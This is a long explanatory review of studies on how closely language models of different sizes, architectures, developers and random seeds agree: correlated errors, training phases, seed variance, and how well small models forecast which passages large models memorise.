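Two models can give identical answers and still have quite different representations. Suppose a layer represents each input with two numbers. Multiplying the second number by ten and dividing the next layer's weight on it by ten leaves every output the same, but changes the distances between inputs. Before the change, an input at (0, 0) was closer to one at (0, 1) than to one at (3, 0). Afterward, the input at (0, 1) has moved to (0, 10), so the one at (3, 0) is closer.

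Training does not necessarily remove this freedom, even with more data. Shi and colleagues trained pairs of simple linear networks to compress data and reconstruct it. With ordinary gradient descent, none of the 48 pairs had closely matching representations, as measured by neighbours, distances or CKA, however many examples they trained on. With weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, the pairs matched reliably once they had enough data.

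Real language models have less freedom because, as Murphy and Brostow point out, their layers rescale each vector to a standard length before using it. Later layers can undo a rotation of the vectors, which preserves the angles between them, but they cannot generally undo a stretch in one direction. This limits how far two descriptions of the same calculation can differ, but two models may still reach the same answer by different calculations. Huh and colleagues suggest that a network with a million parameters may well detect a dog quite differently from one with a billion.

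Similar representations can also lead to different answers. If two models have identical vectors but opposite weights in the last layer, one will output "yes" whenever the other outputs "no". Less extreme cases are easy to miss because a similarity score averages over many inputs and thousands of directions, while a particular answer may depend on just one direction.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters had similar representations but disagreed in their reasoning. Its untrained models had a CKA similarity of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for the trained ones. The untrained models' similarity may come partly from chance effects of width, and more from their shared design. Whatever the cause, a high CKA between a weak and a strong model is poor evidence that they will answer alike unless it is well above the score for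 untrained networks of the same design.

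## The view that shared ingredients make models alike

Networks of the same design can have similar representations before training, so some of the similarity between models may come from how developers build them. A sceptic can argue that similar behaviour has the same source. Most developers train transformers on text from the same public web, refine them with similar methods, and use existing models to write or label part of the training data. Models made this way might behave alike even if nothing about language or learning required it.

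On this view, forecasts should work best between models built in the same way. The Pythia models share almost every ingredient except size, so the small ones should be a good guide to the large ones. If a developer trained its next model on different text, with a new architecture or training method, today's models might predict its behaviour poorly.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) attributes similar mistakes by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to three shared ingredients: overlapping web data, similar training from human feedback, and the transformer design. The three models estimated the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known, and their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Correlations this high can arise even between unrelated forecasters, because each error is the forecaster's probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and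 the outcome is the same for both. If half the events happened, and two forecasters independently picked random probabilities with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, their errors would have a correlation of 0.86. Evidence for shared ingredients therefore has to come from agreement beyond what unrelated models would show.

### Choosing the same wrong answer

Competent models agree on right answers however they were built, so wrong answers are more informative. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) took multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's and Stanford's Helm. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. They then used a regression to estimate how this rate varied with what the models had in common.

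| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer when both erred | 42% | 60% |
| Rate if models picked wrong answers at random | 13% | 33% |
| Effect of a shared developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Effect of a shared base architecture | +7.6 points | not measured |

The random rate is lower on Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options, while Helm's have four.

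Models that share a developer or an architecture do agree more, as the sceptic expects. But the architecture effect may partly reflect shared weights, because many of the Hugging Face models were made by further training the same few base models. Some models may also have undisclosed connections. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues know of no published link between the two models.

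On Helm, accuracy mattered more than a shared developer in whether two models chose the same wrong answer. According to the regression, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average would choose the same wrong answer about 74% of the time. If one is a standard deviation above average and the other a standard deviation below, the figure is 57%. A weak model therefore predicts a strong model's mistakes less well than another strong model does.

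The random rates in the table are probably too low, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose that, on every question, 70% of mistaken models choose one wrong answer, 20% choose another and 10% choose the third. When two models that err independently are both wrong, they will then give the same answer 54% of the time (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01), close to the 60% on Helm. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. The sceptic can reply that an answer may be tempting because every model read the same misleading text, but the leaderboard results can't show whether the text was the cause or the question would mislead any reader.

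The multiple-choice format can also create agreement. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for sets of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together, as they would if the questions required the same knowledge. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters. It followed the letters when Ali rotated the options, and it depended on a single small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Models that favour the same letter when guessing will give some of the same wrong answers even if they haven't learned the same mistake.

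### Correcting for accuracy

Overall agreement between models rises with accuracy even if they have nothing in common. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they match on right or wrong 82% of the time. Two independent models with 50% accuracy match only half the time. An earlier measure, called error consistency, corrects for this:

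error consistency = (observed match − expected match) / (1 − expected match)

If the two 90% models match on 91% of questions, their error consistency is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out that this measure counts two different wrong answers as a match and ignores how confident the models are. Their replacement, CAPA, uses the same formula with different inputs. The observed match becomes the probability that the models would give the same answer if each picked an option at random according to its own probabilities. The expected match assumes that each model keeps its average probability for the right answer and spreads the rest evenly over the wrong ones.

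They applied CAPA to 130 models on two collections of hard questions, MMLU-Pro and Big-Bench Hard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group. Models in the more accurate groups were clearly more similar to each other. Question difficulty did not explain the trend, since similarity was nearly the same on easy and hard questions and only slightly higher on the hardest.

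CAPA has its own weakness, because it can rise with confidence alone. Two identical models that always give two options equal probability score 0, since their sampled answers match only half the time, as independent models' would. If both instead put all their probability on the same answers, they would score 1. Goel and colleagues report consistent trends with other measures, so growing confidence is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

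The trend was steeper among models fine-tuned to follow instructions than among base models, which have learned only to predict text. Goel and colleagues suggest that developers used similar instruction datasets. Their comparison of a Mamba model with transformers of similar size and accuracy points the same way:

| CAPA between | Base versions | Instruction-tuned versions |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 Mamba and Falcon3 transformer | 0.06 | 0.11 |
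| Falcon3 Mamba and Llama 3.1 transformer | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Falcon3 transformer and Llama 3.1 transformer | 0.04 | 0.17 |

Every pair became more alike after instruction tuning, and the two transformers from different developers became four times as similar. Goel and colleagues conclude that architecture may matter less than training data and fine-tuning. But their figures also show some effect of architecture. The Mamba model was less than half as similar to Llama and to Mistral as the Falcon transformer was. They tested only one Mamba model in each version, though, so this could be a peculiarity of that model.

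### Learning from other models' outputs

If developers train on answers from the same few existing models, their models could inherit the same mistakes. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers, partly to keep such copying out of their results. This cannot exclude it entirely, because two developers can both train on the outputs of a third developer's model.

Another of their experiments, designed to study how a strong model learns from a weak one, also shows how much a model can pick up by copying another. They used 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks, each with two possible answers. In each pair, they trained a weak model of 1 to 3 billion parameters on correct answers, had it label new examples, and then trained a strong model of 7 to 9 billion parameters on those labels. For comparison, they trained a second copy of the strong model on correct answers.

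When the weak model got a test question wrong and the comparison copy got it right, the strong model that had learned from the weak one gave the weak model's wrong answer 28% of the time. When the weak model and the comparison copy were both right, the strong model was wrong only about 3% of the time. The strong model also picked up some of the weak model's knowledge, correctly answering 42% of the questions that the weak model got right and the comparison copy got wrong, compared with 12% of those that both got wrong.

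These differences may arise partly because questions that one model gets wrong are harder for every model. Still, training on another model's answers apparently transfers some of its particular mistakes to new questions. The transfer is far from complete, since the strong model avoided 72% of the mistakes that its comparison copy avoided. The tasks were narrow and used single-word labels, and there is little direct evidence on how much of the agreement between commercial models comes from this kind of copying.

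### Models from different families

If each developer's own ingredients caused most shared mistakes, models from different families should err much more independently. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 open models from five families, ranging from 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. The models judged whether claims from five datasets were true. The team studied how often two models accepted the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ (rho), then:

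shared errors = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap between independent errors. The second is the extra overlap that comes from correlation.

Besides the models' own answers, the team used probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. With one type of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 for models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families. With another, the averages were 0.42 and 0.35. So most of the correlation remained when the models came from different developers.

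The overlap in errors barely changed. By the formula, two models that each accept 20% of false claims would both accept 9.8% of them at a correlation of 0.36, and 8.2% at a correlation of 0.26. In the data, the share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with the first type of probe and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with the second. Among pairs of models similar in size, even the difference in correlation was no longer statistically clear, although there were only 72 such comparisons.

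The measurement method explains little of this. The two probes in each pair learned from the same labelled claims, which could have given them the same errors. But when Gorbett and colleagues trained them on separate claims, the correlation fell by 0.04 for one type and hardly changed for the other.

These results are evidence against the idea that shared errors come from ingredients specific to each developer. The errors could still come from ingredients the whole industry shares, because all five families are transformers trained largely on public text. Comparing existing models cannot test this explanation, since they all have those ingredients. To test it, researchers have to train models that differ in one ingredient and share the others.

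### Three architectures on the same text

Michaelov and colleagues did this for architecture. They trained 18 small models on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages: six transformers with Pythia's design, six Mamba models and six RWKV models, with 130 to 169 million parameters each. For each of six seeds, one model of each architecture read the same passages at the same steps. All the models divided text into the same tokens. Each trained for 4,000 steps of about half a million tokens, or 2 billion in total.

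The team then measured the log probability that each model gave to tens of thousands of words in sentences that were not in the training text. From step 80, only 2% of the way through training, the correlation between any two models was at least 0.93 at every checkpoint, whether they differed in seed, architecture or both.

This is good evidence that the transformer design is not what makes language models agree, and it fits Betker's claim that the dataset matters more than the architecture. However, two models this highly correlated can still give the same word quite different probabilities. Suppose the log-probabilities of different words have a standard deviation of 3 nats in both models. With a correlation of 0.93, the models would typically differ by about 1.1 nats on the same word, so one would give it about three times the probability the other did.

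### Three simple predictors

To find out what the models had in common, Michaelov and colleagues tried to predict their log-probabilities from three properties of each word:

- its frequency in a large body of text
- its 5-gram probability, meaning how often it follows the preceding four words
- its similarity in meaning to the earlier words in the sentence

In "she spread butter on the toast", for example, "toast" is a fairly uncommon word, but it often follows "spread butter on the" and is related in meaning to "butter". The team measured similarity in meaning with fastText, an older system that represents words as lists of numbers, with similar lists for related words. They then used regression to find the weight for each property that best fitted the model's predictions at that point in training.

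The weight on frequency first rose steeply, then fell while the weight on 5-gram probability rose. Finally, the weights levelled off. These three phases occurred in all three architectures, in Pythia models of every size, and in GPT-2 models that another team had trained. Large models moved further from word frequency than small ones did, so a small model is a biased guide to a large one in this respect.

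At the peak of the first phase, the three properties explained 86% to 98% of the variation in a model's log-probabilities, depending on the model. High correlations between models at this stage mostly reflect that every model has learned which words are common. If one shared property explains 90% of the variation in each of two models' log-probabilities, the two sets will have a correlation of 0.9 even if the remaining variation is unrelated.

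The later correlations are more informative because the three properties explain less of the variation as training continues, although never less than half after the earliest steps. Suppose they explain 70% of the variation in each of two models, with each property weighted the same in both. If the remaining 30% were unrelated, the models' correlation would be 0.70. For it to reach 0.93, the remaining parts must have a correlation of about 0.77. So the models probably share much more than these simple statistics, though some of what they share may be equally mundane, such as the frequencies of longer phrases.

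The choice of dataset seems to matter little for the phases. Word statistics from OpenWebText predicted the behaviour of models trained on the Pile about as well as the Pile's own statistics did, and vice versa. This weakens the idea that models pass through the same phases because developers use the same files, since any large collection of English has similar word frequencies and common phrases. The result is less informative about facts and opinions, which vary more from one collection to another.

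All 18 models were small and trained briefly, and all learned by predicting the next token. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that this task may be the decisive cause of the phases. On a poster about the work, they leave open whether language models must go through these phases or just happen to.

### Where architecture makes a difference

Architecture has a clearer effect on how much compute a model needs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared transformers with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that were standard before 2017. They trained models of about 2 to 29 million parameters and tuned the learning rate for each design. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The transformer's advantage therefore grows with scale, so an experiment at one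 small size would underestimate the advantage at larger sizes.

Changes within the transformer design behaved differently. Gundlach and colleagues took a modern transformer and reversed four improvements made since 2017, including the way it encodes word positions. The older version was less efficient by about the same factor at every scale, so a small experiment can reliably measure that kind of improvement.

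Earlier work on speech models gave a similar result. *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (2021) found that LSTMs and transformers approached the same loss floor at different rates, with exponents of 0.167 and 0.197. Ten times more compute removes about 32% of an LSTM's loss above the floor and 36% of a transformer's. The LSTM was better at small sizes, but the trends implied that the transformer would eventually overtake it. We would expect a shared floor if the data determines the lowest reachable loss and the architecture affects only how much compute is needed to approach it.

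The best balance of model size and training data for a given compute budget can also depend on architecture. The compute a transformer uses to compare tokens grows with the square of the passage length. In xLSTM, a recent recurrent design, compute grows only in proportion to length. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) found that longer passages make the best transformer for a given budget much smaller, but barely change the best size for an xLSTM. A developer who used the transformer's balance for an xLSTM could therefore scale it badly, which would also disturb the shared training curve that loss forecasts rely on.

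### Data, architecture and the relation between losses

Two architectures may need different amounts of compute to reach a given loss and still behave alike once they reach it. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested this with more than 6,000 checkpoints. They plotted each model's loss on one body of text against its loss on another, or against its loss on the correct answers to test questions. As a model trains, it traces a curve:

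loss on B ≈ K × (loss on A − floor on A)^κ + floor on B

The constants K and κ (kappa) relate progress on A to progress on B. If two models follow the same curve and have equal loss on A, they also have equal loss on B.

The researchers changed one ingredient at a time. Training on a different dataset moved the curve substantially, and even removing near-duplicate documents from the Pile shifted it slightly. Replacing a Llama transformer with a Mamba model of the same size made very little difference. Changing how the models divided text into tokens had a minor effect, and model size, passage length and optimizer settings had almost none. One set of transformers from another team did not fit the pattern, possibly because those models used the same parameters to read tokens and to predict them.

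The data largely determine which curve a model follows, while architecture and compute determine how far along the curve it gets. But a Mamba model and a transformer at the same point on a curve may still answer particular questions differently.

This evidence supports the sceptic more strongly on data than on architecture. Of the ingredients that Mayilvahanan and colleagues varied, the training text had the largest effect, and it is also the one that today's developers most obviously share. But this makes the sceptic's view hard to distinguish from the view that training data gives models a shared target. Both views imply that models trained on very different text would agree less. They differ mainly over how much a developer could change the text while still teaching a model the same language and facts.

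A successor that replaced the transformer but still trained on web text would probably resemble, on average, current models with the same loss, even if it needed a different amount of compute to reach that loss. The controlled experiments give much less reason to expect this of a successor trained mainly on other models' outputs, or of one that learned from something other than predicting text, because they included no such models.

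## Whether training runs that diverge early come together again

The competing explanations make different predictions about training runs that differ only in their seed. If the data determines a target that all networks share, runs may differ at first but should become alike as their excess loss approaches zero. If all networks learn in exactly the same order, runs with equal loss should never differ much. If networks approach a shared scaling limit or shared representations, larger networks should vary less from seed to seed. If shared ingredients are the whole explanation, runs with identical ingredients should behave almost identically.

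### Four phases

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared such runs throughout training. They used PolyPythias models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with five seeds at each size. They gave every checkpoint the same 4,662 tokens of text and computed the KL divergence between the predictions of each pair of runs at every token. The average shows how far apart the runs are. It went through four phases:

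| Training steps | Divergence between seeds | What the models are learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Hardly changes | Almost nothing yet |
| 16 to 256 | Falls sharply | How common each token is |
| 256 to 2,000 | Rises sharply | How to use the preceding text |
| After 2,000 | Falls slowly in larger models, stays roughly level in the smallest | How to use context better, including distant context |

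Before training, every model gives nearly equal probability to all tokens. The models then learn word frequencies, which are the same for every seed, so their predictions become very similar. The predictions diverge when the models begin to use context. These changes all happen in the first 1.4% of training.

The runs stop diverging at about step 2,000, when the models also become better at using text from much earlier in a passage. Researchers link this ability to induction heads, parts of a network that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that induction heads may also stabilise training, but their evidence is only that the two changes happen at the same time.

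From then on, training runs of larger models came back together faster than those of smaller ones. Runs of the smallest models ended about as far apart as they had been before training began.

### How loss can fall while models grow apart

The loss of these models fell steadily throughout, even while the runs were diverging. This is possible because two models can improve on different parts of the text.

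Suppose a text has two kinds of context, each with only one correct next word. At first, models A and B both give the correct word a probability of 0.1 and the common word "the" a probability of 0.9. Each has a loss of 2.30 nats, and the divergence between them is zero. Then A learns the first kind of context and B learns the second, each raising the correct word's probability to 0.9 in the kind it has learned. Their average loss falls to 1.20 nats, but the divergence between them rises to 1.76. Once both models have learned both kinds, the loss is 0.11 and the divergence is zero again.

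A model with the capacity to use only one kind of context would stop at the middle stage. This may be why training runs of the smallest models never come back together. Fehlauer and colleagues likewise suggest that a model may need a certain size to learn stable predictions, though they did not test the cause.

The third phase is evidence against a strict version of the shared-order view, in which all runs learn the same details at the same time. A looser version could still be true, since every run learns word frequencies before context. The view that the data determine a shared target is consistent with all four phases, because the small Pythia models never get close to zero excess loss.

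### What correlation can hide

Several earlier studies, such as the comparison of three architectures by Michaelov and colleagues, measured similarity by correlating the log-probabilities that models gave to the same words. Even a perfect correlation can miss large differences, as in this example with a three-word vocabulary:

| Word | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| house | 0.29 | 0.11 |
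| lantern | 0.14 | 0.01 |

Each word is half as probable as the one above it in model A, and an eighth as probable in model B. The two models' log-probabilities (before rounding) therefore lie on a straight line, and their correlation is exactly 1. But B puts much more of its probability on the top word than A does, and the KL divergence from A to B is 0.36 nats.

Correlation can also make similar models look different. Fehlauer and colleagues point out that two untrained models both give nearly equal probability to every token, but their predictions have a correlation near zero because the tiny deviations from equal probability are random.

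### Common words and rare words

The average divergence hides large differences between words. When the next token was common, the runs stopped growing apart fairly early in the third phase, but when it was rare, they diverged sharply and ended training further apart than they had started. Runs also agreed more on function words, such as "the" and "of", than on nouns, adjectives and verbs. Nouns were among the worst, with final agreement no better than before training.

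In a list of example tokens, the divergence between runs was about 0.41 nats for typical tokens. It was 0.01 for "ptions", a fragment that completes a longer word, and 2.87 for "LEY", a fragment in capital letters. Runs agreed strongly on tokens that the trained model predicted with near certainty. Among less certain tokens, how surprising a token was had little effect on how much the runs diverged.

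Runs agree least on rare content words, which often carry specific facts. This fits the idea that models learn frequent things before rare ones.

Fehlauer and colleagues checked their results on BLiMP, a test of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. They found broadly the same phases in how each model divided its probability between the two sentences. They also examined MultiBERT, a set of models trained to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. They could not observe the first two phases there because the public checkpoints skip from the start of training to step 20,000, but the runs did diverge and then slowly come back together.

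### Runs settle on different answers

PolyPythias (van der Wal et al.) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions instead of their probabilities. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for identical answers. On two science tests, agreement between runs with different seeds peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. The early peak probably arose because untrained models all gave the same wrong answers.

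Each run's agreement with its own final answers kept rising after step 10,000, but the runs' answers did not become more similar to one another.

This does not necessarily conflict with the slow reconvergence in KL divergence. If one run gives two options probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, and another gives them 0.49 and 0.51, the divergence between the runs is less than 0.001 nats, but their most likely answers differ. The finding still limits item-level forecasts, because a small model cannot reliably predict an answer that changes when developers retrain the large model with a new seed.

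Scores can vary with the seed in larger models too. *Physics of Language Models*, a 2025 study, trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, using eight seeds. It reported that accuracy on several tests varied greatly, even when every run received the same data in the same order. HellaSwag scores and perplexity on Wikipedia text were relatively stable.

### Unusual runs and an attempt to forecast them

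Of the 50 training runs in PolyPythias, only two had clearly abnormal scores. Both were of 410-million-parameter models and had sudden jumps in loss. Van der Wal and colleagues tried to detect such failures from the networks' parameters. They calculated statistics for each checkpoint, such as the parameters' overall magnitude. They then used a hidden Markov model, which divides a sequence into stages, to assign each checkpoint to one of five states. Normal runs went through the states in order, while the two abnormal runs skipped a state and later returned to earlier ones. The abnormal runs departed from the normal order long before their test scores dropped.

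The team then defined the states using a smaller model's checkpoints and applied them to the 410-million-parameter runs. They used the number of checkpoints in each state to predict each run's final accuracy. The fit was close to perfect with states from models of 31, 70 or 160 million parameters (R² of 0.96 or 0.97), but R² was only 0.18 with states from the 14-million-parameter model.

This is much less useful than a forecast made in advance. It required checkpoints from the large run and became reliable only after at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps. The regression was also fitted to the same ten scores it was meant to predict, two of which were far below the rest. Among the 160-million-parameter runs, none of which failed, the same kind of regression explained 3% of the differences in accuracy.

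The result modestly supports the idea of a shared scaling limit, since parameter statistics seem to follow similar stages in networks of different sizes. It doesn't show that a small model can predict which seed will cause a large run to fail.

### Similar timing inside the networks

Networks can develop on the same schedule even while their predictions grow apart. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) looked for attention heads that focus on the token immediately before the current one. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that determine which earlier tokens it uses. He searched nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters.

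These heads appeared around step 1,000 in models of every size. For each model and checkpoint, Trott measured how strongly the most focused head attended to the previous token. The curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between runs of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. In larger models, the heads appeared slightly earlier, developed faster and became more focused. Their location was much less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter model, for instance, they usually formed in the third layer with some seeds and in the fourth with others.

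The heads appeared during the third phase, when the runs' predictions were diverging. This supports the idea that models acquire broad abilities in a shared order, without necessarily applying them to the same words. The high correlations are partly unsurprising, because any two curves that rise once at about the same time will correlate strongly. Trott also measured only where the heads directed attention, not what they contributed to the predictions.

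Van der Wal and colleagues found similar timing when they trained simple classifiers to extract linguistic information, such as parts of speech and topics, from the models' internal states. The classifiers' scores over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between model sizes. This figure pools seven tasks, so the correlation may be high partly because some tasks are easier than others at every size.

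An earlier study, *Tending Towards Stability* (Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery, 2024), examined when each layer settles by using CKA to compare the activity of Pythia layers during training with their activity at the end. After 20% of training, the average similarity in the 2.8-billion-parameter model was about 0.8 for one type of component and 0.7 for the other. In the models with 70 and 160 million parameters, it was about 0.5. Layers near the input settled first at every size.

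Diehl Martinez and colleagues also found that layers whose parameters used more of the available dimensions tended to settle earlier. In small models, the later layers tended to use fewer dimensions as training went on. This might help explain why small runs do not come back together, but it is only a correlation. The study also compared each run with its own final state, so it cannot show that different runs settle into the same state and gives little support to the shared-representations view.

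### Why larger models might vary less

There is a theoretical reason to expect larger networks to depend less on their seed. For a model that predicts a number, the expected squared error has three parts:

expected error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the difference between the truth and the average prediction over many training runs. Variance measures how far individual runs fall from that average, and noise is the unpredictable part of the data. In many experiments and simplified mathematical models, variance rises with network size until the network is just large enough to fit all its training examples, then falls. This size is called the interpolation threshold. Near it, a network has few ways to fit every example, so a small change in the data or starting parameters can alter the result greatly. A larger network can fit the examples in many ways, and training tends to find smoother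 solutions that vary less between runs.

*A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018) found that variance fell as networks trained on handwritten digits became wider, even with only 100 training images. The trend was different as networks became deeper. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) cites theoretical work in which variance is inversely proportional to width.

How much networks vary also depends on how researchers match them. In an experiment with eight image classifiers at each width, *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations* (2023) found that wider networks varied more during training because they learned faster, but varied less than narrow ones when compared at equal accuracy.

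These results apply only loosely to language models. Pythia models train on most of their text only once or twice and never come close to fitting it exactly, so they are not past the interpolation threshold in the usual sense. The result for width also comes from the older theories of wide networks, in which internal features stay fixed during training.

### Evidence from larger models

The multi-seed studies by Fehlauer and colleagues and the PolyPythias team stop at 410 million parameters. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, extended the comparison to 9.7 billion, using fully trained Delphi models with three seeds at each of 11 sizes. They combined the predictions of several runs by averaging their log-probabilities and normalizing, then measured how far the combined model's loss fell below the average loss of the individual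 runs. This reduction equals the average KL divergence from the combined prediction to the individual ones, so it is zero if all the runs agree.

| Models | Parameters | Disagreement (nats per byte) | Share of excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14 million | 0.047 | 8% |
| Pythia | 410 million | 0.030 | 12% |
| Delphi | 447 million | 0.031 | 9% |
| Delphi | 9.7 billion | 0.016 | 14% |

Larger models vary less between seeds, as the scaling-limit view implies, but the variance falls slowly with size. If variance were inversely proportional to width, doubling the number of parameters would reduce it by 29% in networks that grow only wider, or by 21% in networks whose depth grows in proportion to width. The fitted trends imply a reduction of about 9% in Pythia and 13% in Delphi. The larger Delphi models also trained on more text, so their decline may not be due to size alone. Disagreement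 between seeds fell most slowly on the tokens hardest to predict.

The last column of the table shows that most of a model's error is common to all seeds. Even for the largest Delphi models, averaging an unlimited number of runs would leave about 86% of the excess loss. The exact percentage depends on the estimated loss floor, but it suggests that runs of a given size are much more alike than they would have to be at that distance from the truth. This favours a shared order of learning or a shared scaling limit as the explanation for their similarity, over the shared data target alone.

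Larger models differ less from one another overall, but the part of their error that varies with the random seed makes up a larger share of their excess loss.

In *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, Izzo (2026) tested more directly whether training runs converge on the distribution of the data. Izzo counted how often each token followed many strings in the Pile and compared these frequencies with the predictions of PolyPythias models. If runs scattered independently around the data, they should usually be further from one another than from the data, because their errors would add up. This was true at 70 million parameters, but at the two larger sizes tested, the runs were closer to one another than to the data. Izzo infers that models of a given size approach a typical distribution of their own, with random variation around it.

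The results for small models are hard to reconcile. By Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' measure, even the 70-million-parameter Pythia runs shared about 90% of their excess loss. Izzo used strings from the training data and total variation distance, while Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used recent web pages and KL divergence. Either difference could have affected the results.

### How far runs really come back together

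The learning rate may partly explain the slow reconvergence in Pythia. It rises until roughly step 2,000, about when the runs stop diverging, and then falls for the rest of training. Runs could look more alike because the random variation in their parameters shrinks as the rate falls. The learning rate cannot be the only cause, since it also fell in the smallest models, whose runs did not reconverge.

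To remove this problem, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained their own models, with up to 170 million parameters, to predict text one byte at a time. Before each measurement, they copied the model and lowered the copy's learning rate to zero. After an early stage, disagreement between models trained with different seeds hardly changed with further training. However, relative to model size, these runs covered only about as much text as the first eighth of the 410-million-parameter Pythia run, so the models could still come together again later.

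They also copied partly trained models and continued training each copy on the remaining text in a different order. According to the formula they fitted, copies that separate after an eighth of training end up with about a third less disagreement than fully independent runs. Sharing that first eighth would matter little if later training erased early differences, so runs seem to keep lasting traces of their early training, at least in small models. But changing only the order of the remaining text still produces about two thirds of the usual disagreement.

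## What a weak model gets right and wrong about a strong one

Strong models that differ only in their random training seed still answer some questions differently, so even one of them would be an imperfect guide to another. A weak model should be a worse guide, and how much worse depends on the behaviour being forecast, mostly on whether the weak model already shows it.

### Which passages a model memorises

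Language models sometimes repeat passages of their training text word for word, which is a serious problem if a passage contains private information. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) tested whether a developer could predict which passages a large model would memorise. They gave each Pythia model the first 32 tokens of a training passage and let it continue with the most probable token at every step. They counted the passage as memorised if the next 32 tokens all matched the original.

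They then used each smaller model's memorised passages as a forecast for the 12-billion-parameter model. Precision is the share of the small model's memorised passages that the large model also memorised. Recall is the share of the large model's memorised passages that the small model had memorised too. The last three columns apply these figures to 1,000 passages that the large model memorised:

| Forecasting model | Precision | Recall | Passages flagged | Correct | Missed |
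|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.956 | 0.197 | 206 | 197 | 803 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.926 | 0.554 | 598 | 554 | 446 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.884 | 0.795 | 899 | 795 | 205 |

When the smallest model has memorised a passage, the largest almost always has too. But the smallest model memorises only a fifth of what the largest does.

The small model's recall is low mostly because it memorises so little. It flags 206 passages, so it could find at most 206 of the 1,000, a recall of 0.206. The large model also memorises almost all the passages that the small model does, as we would expect if models acquire nested sets of skills.

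A developer can take little reassurance from the fact that a small model has not memorised a passage. Suppose the large model memorises 1,000 of 100,000 passages, or 1%. The 70-million-parameter model has not memorised 99,794 of them, and the large model will memorise 803 of those, or 0.8%. The small model's result therefore lowers the estimated risk only from 1% to 0.8%. Biderman and colleagues point out that missing a passage is the more serious kind of error, because a false alarm wastes a cheap experiment, while a missed passage may leak from a finished model.

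Testing the large model partway through its training is not much better. After 16% of its training, the 12-billion-parameter model had memorised only half of the passages it would eventually memorise. After 58%, it had memorised 71.1% of them. Fully training the 6.9-billion-parameter model takes about as much compute as that 58%, and it memorised 79.5% of the same passages. An earlier draft of the paper reported much higher figures for partial runs because of an error in the analysis code.

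These figures come from one run of each size, so they cannot show how many of the same passages a second 12-billion-parameter run would memorise. Repeating the test can also change the result. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) repeated it on samples of the memorised passages, and 10% to 20% failed. The models usually got only a few tokens wrong, probably because of small numerical differences between computer systems.

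### Better forecasts of memorisation

In a yes-or-no test, a model that gets 31 of the 32 tokens right counts the same as one that gets none, so Eichin and colleagues looked at the loss on each passage. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the average loss on passages it would eventually memorise diverged from the average loss on others within the first 1% of training.

They trained a simple classifier on 128 passages, half of which the finished model had memorised. At step 10,000, 7% of the way through training, the classifier labelled 84% of the passages correctly using the loss alone. Accuracy rose to 91% when they added other measures, such as whether training on other text tends to undo what the model has learned about the passage. The added measures helped more for the 6.9-billion-parameter model, raising accuracy from 77% to 88%.

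The results are not comparable with the recall figures of Biderman and colleagues, because memorised passages are much rarer in real training data than in this sample. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 90% of memorised passages and 90% of the others. If a model memorises 100 out of 10,000 passages, the classifier will find 90 of them but also wrongly flag 990 others.

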